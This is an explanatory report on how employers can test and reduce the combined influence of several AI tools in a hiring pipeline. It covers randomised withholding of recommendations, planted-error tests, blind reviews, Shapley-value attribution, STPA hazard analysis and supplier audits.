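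Suppose an employer uses AI tools to fill 100 vacancies and fills another 100 without them, assigning the vacancies at random so that the two applicant pools contain about the same number of capable people, *C*. With the tools, 70 of the people hired turn out to be capable, and without them, 60 do. The employer therefore missed *C* − 70 capable applicants with the tools and *C* − 60 without. The employer doesn't know *C*, but it cancels out when one number is subtracted from the other, which shows that the employer missed about ten fewer capable applicants with the tools.

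Severity needs a separate measure, since wrongly rejecting someone for a permanent job usually matters more than getting a candidate's hobbies wrong. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. A risk with a probability below 5% scores 1 for likelihood, and one between 5% and 20% scores 2.

Scoring each tool separately can understate risk here too. If each of five tools independently has a 4% chance of causing a serious failure, each gets a likelihood of 1. The chance that at least one causes a serious failure is 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%, which gets a likelihood of 2. With an impact of 4, the score is 4 for each tool but 8 for the pipeline. The toolkit includes questions about third-party software, so a careful team could enter the whole pipeline as one solution.

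### Withholding recommendations

The clearest way to measure deference is to hide the recommendation in some cases at random. The tool still produces and stores it, so the assessor can see how often people make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues measured this in the Dane County trial, where a risk tool recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations.

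| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without payment | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the tool chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, an increase of only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, so deferring to it more would probably have made the decisions worse.

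This test can mislead if using the tool has changed how people work without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this possibility. They separate four effects. In an invented example, managers pick the best finalist this often:

| | Never used the tool before | Used it for months |
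|---|---|---|
| Tool hidden | 60% | 54% |
| Tool shown | 68% | 64% |

The *immediate effect* of seeing the tool for the first time is +8 points. The *habituation effect*, which develops over months, is −4, perhaps because managers check less. These add up to a *global effect* of +4, the difference between always having the tool and never having it. The *skilling effect* is −6, because managers who lose the tool after months of use do worse than those who never had it.

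An employer that hid the tool in a few random cases after months of use would compare 64% with 54% and conclude that the tool adds 10 points. More than half of that difference would come from the managers' lost skill. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some staff to use the tool throughout and some never to use it, while others start or stop at staggered times. This design needs more staff than many employers have.

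Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. In hiring, hiding a score leaves the applicant with an ordinary human decision. Hiding a warning that a patient may have sepsis would be much harder to justify.

### Planting errors

Withholding a recommendation shows whether people follow it, but not whether they would notice a bad one. To test that, the assessor can plant a known error and see who catches it.

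*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and its errors were frequent and deliberate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

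Airports use planted errors to test their security screeners every day. X-ray machines project images of weapons onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screeners notice. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the fake weapons also tended to catch more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through.

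The scores became reasonably reliable, at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 100 fake images per person. A score that affects someone's job should reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Under the formula that Buser and colleagues used, raising reliability from *r* to *R* requires multiplying the number of images by

*R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)).

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.9 times as many images, or about 390 per person. No hiring manager will see 390 planted errors, so an employer should use this test to judge the process, not individual managers.

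What the test reveals depends on where the error is placed. If a summary leaves out a qualification that is in the CV, the test shows whether the manager opens the file. Adding an irrelevant item to the interview rubric shows whether anyone reviews the rubric. If the CV organiser shortens someone's experience and no later reader can see the original, the test can't show how carefully those readers check, because they had no way to catch the error.

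A fake weapon delays a passenger by only a few seconds, because the system removes it and the screener looks again, but a planted error in a real application could lose someone a job. Employers should therefore use invented applicants, or at least correct the error before any decision takes effect. Staff should also know that such tests happen, as the airport screeners did. The ICO's *Human review* guidance lists a version of this test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for organisations that rely on human reviewers.

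### Shuffled lists, blind reviews and rejected files

Shuffling the five finalists tests whether their order affects whom the manager hires. If position has no effect, about 20% of hires should come from each place on the list. If 35% come from the top place over 200 vacancies, the order is helping some candidates. Shuffling is fair in that every finalist has the same chance of the top place, but it removes any useful information in the ranking. An employer could shuffle only candidates whose scores are nearly equal.

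In a blind second review, someone who hasn't seen the scores or summaries reads the finalists' full files and chooses. Two blind reviewers are better than one, because comparing their choices shows how often people disagree without AI. Suppose the reviewers agree with each other in 75% of vacancies but with the manager in only 55%. The 20-point gap suggests that the AI material, or something else that only the manager saw, is changing the choice. To test the earlier tools too, the reviewers would have to choose from a wider group than the five finalists. The review also gives more people access to private information, so the employer should limit who takes part and how long they keep the files.

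Neither test covers the 950 people the ranking tool excluded. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* points out that a manager may properly consider a successful candidate's application but reject another with one click because of a low score. Checking only the successful applications would therefore overstate the manager's involvement.

If a recruiter reads 60 of the 950 rejected files at random and finds three people who belonged on the shortlist, the best estimate is that about 48 were wrongly rejected. The 95% interval is wide, from about 16 to 130, but it still rules out the tool having missed nobody. At five minutes a file, the check takes five hours. The best time to do it is before sending the rejections, because afterwards the employer may find that it wronged someone and have no job left to offer. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*,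 the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for bias and review it monthly.

### Dividing joint influence among the tools

Once the employer knows the tools' joint influence, it may want to know how much of it came from each tool. Asking a language model to read the logs and name the step at fault is a poor method. Shah reports that the best accuracy on one benchmark of this task was about 14%.

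The question has several answers, as the example of the three ranking tools shows. All three tools favour Ann, each reference ranking would favour Ben, and the manager hires whoever gets at least two of the three votes.

| Measure | Each tool | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one tool at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the only way of dividing a total that meets a certain set of fairness conditions, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) recounts. To calculate it, the assessor replaces the tools in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the joint influence when its turn comes. For tool *i*, this is

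φᵢ = average over all orders of [*I*(earlier tools and *i*) − *I*(earlier tools)].

In the example, only the second replacement changes the hire. Each tool comes second in two of the six possible orders, so its share is one third.

*Degree of responsibility* measures how close a tool came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this tool. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter was decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the election is won 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If three tools vote and all agree, one other tool has to switch first, so each tool has a responsibility of 1/2.

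Each number suits a different decision. The one-at-a-time figure predicts the effect of fixing a single tool, which is zero here. The Shapley value can help divide the cost of testing or compensation, because the shares add up to the total. The degree of responsibility is useful for detecting redundancy. A tool with an influence of 0 and a responsibility of 1/2 is one change away from controlling the hire, so the employer shouldn't ignore it.

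None of these numbers measures fault. Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. They add that legal arguments may depend more on what someone should have known, which would matter for a vendor that never asked what else the employer was using.

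Dividing the influence fairly doesn't reduce the total. If the employer bought nine agreeing ranking tools instead of three, each tool's Shapley value would fall from 33% to 11%, but together the tools would still control every hire. The employer could therefore comply with a rule that limited each tool to 20% just by buying more tools.

Like joint influence, Shapley values depend on the reference outputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra tool. Shah reduces the work by sampling some of the orders. In an artificial test where two steps caused a failure only together, this method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns by having a language model judge which outputs in a single run supported which others, so its accuracy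 depends on those judgements. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), some of the Shapley value's fairness conditions can fail when a model's outputs are random.

### Hazards between tools that work as specified

Someone has to decide which combinations and faults to try in replacement tests. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method from safety engineering, is a systematic way to find them. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems in which an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

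*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they look for control actions that would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

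In the hiring example, one loss is the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant. Suppose the ranking tool runs on Monday using "five years' experience required". On Tuesday, the manager notices the error and changes it to two years. The scoring tool uses the new criteria, but the ranking tool has already excluded everyone with less than five years. The drafting, ranking and scoring tools have all done what they should, but the manager corrected the mistake too late. The analysis would produce a requirement to rerun the ranking whenever the criteria change.

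Rismani and colleagues applied the method to three AI systems. One was a tool being developed in the Netherlands to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. It is formally decision support, but they argue that it would act as a controller if a hospital required doctors to use it. An analyst should therefore base the diagram on how people use a tool, not on its official description. They also found that updates and retraining can outpace the safeguards around a system. These conclusions come largely from the researchers' own experience applying the method, so they don't show how many accidents it prevents.

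*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to chains of AI actions. Its example is an agent that can read a calendar, move events and send emails. When a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a clashing work meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. Reading, moving and emailing are all permitted, but the combination leaks private information.

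Doshi and colleagues turned this hazard into a rule that blocks private details from reaching the email tool. They checked the rule in a formal model of the agent, and within the model's limits, the software found no sequence of steps that broke it. A hiring pipeline could use a similar rule to stop a request for a sign-language interpreter from reaching the summarising tool. However, such rules depend on correct labels, and labelling a request as private is much easier than labelling a summary as misleading. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, counts a loss of fairness as a loss in the same sense as a loss of assets.

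STPA produces a list of hazards, not a percentage. It is mainly useful here for choosing which tools to test together, and it may reveal problems that never occurred in the past cases.

### Audits across suppliers

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits of language-model systems miss the intermediate steps. Some audits test a model alone, and others test the finished product as a black box. A black-box test may reveal a failure without showing which combination of parts caused it.

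In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another supplier's tool labels the case a crisis, a language model writes a response to the crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone would show only that it responds sensibly to people in crisis.

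Neumann and Singh suggest tracking how information changes at each handover and testing different configurations of the system. They propose this as a research programme and have not carried out such an audit. They also warn that some chains can't be mapped in advance, because AI agents may choose their tools while they work. An auditor would then have to sample the routes the agents took, and could miss rare ones.

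Publishing every detail of a chain would let some applicants write CVs to exploit its tools. Giving an independent auditor confidential access instead would avoid most of this problem.

### Secrecy, updates and small samples

A replacement test needs a tool's inputs and outputs but not its code or weights, so trade secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems. The employer does need permission to export the outputs and a way to feed substitutes into the next tool, which a vendor that sells all five stages as a package may not offer. The best time to ask for both is before signing the contract.

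Updates are harder to deal with because a vendor might change its model a week after an employer finishes 350 hours of testing. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes, but few employers could repeat the full test each time. They could instead keep a fixed set of past vacancies, rerun only the AI steps after an update, and bring managers back if the shortlists change more than they do between reruns without an update.

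An employer with ten vacancies a year can't measure changes in who it hires with any precision. It can learn more from who reaches the shortlist, because each vacancy has 1,000 applicants, although the applicants' results aren't independent. Several employers that use the same tools could also pool their data, perhaps through the vendor, and have someone independent analyze it. The toolkit recommends that people outside the project team do the testing.

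Tests on live applications should come last, after the assessor has learned what they can from past and invented cases. Only live tests show how people behave with a real queue and a real job to fill, but applicants bear the risk and usually get none of the benefit.

### Design changes that reduce joint influence

If the tests show too much influence or too many errors, the employer can change the pipeline instead of just telling managers to be careful.

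| Change | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manager ranks the finalists before seeing scores | Weakens the scoring tool's influence | The other tools have already shaped the choice |
| Each line of a summary links to its source | Makes checking quick | The manager still has to notice a reason to check, and omissions have no link |
| The scoring tool reads original files, not summaries | Stops one omission from causing two bad outputs | Similar models may still share errors |
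| The manager writes the criteria before seeing an AI draft | Gives people more control over the whole process | Managers can write poor criteria too |
| Ten of the 50 shortlist places go to randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off | Lets some people past the ranking tool | Some of the ten will be weaker |

Judging first has the best support from experiments, but changes to the criteria or the shortlist affect many more people.

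Easy access to the originals should help, because research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. Showing the AI's reasoning is a weaker substitute. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a language model often failed to improve their diagnoses or made them worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, but a model's persuasive explanation of its own mistaken answer is unlikely to expose the mistake.

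Asking the manager to confirm every step would probably do little either. Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent requests and stop paying attention, so they propose asking only when an action could cause a real loss.

The employer should repeat the tests after any change and look at errors as well as influence. The random places on the shortlist are a good first change for an employer with little time, because they also give the employer an ongoing sample of applicants the ranking tool would have rejected.
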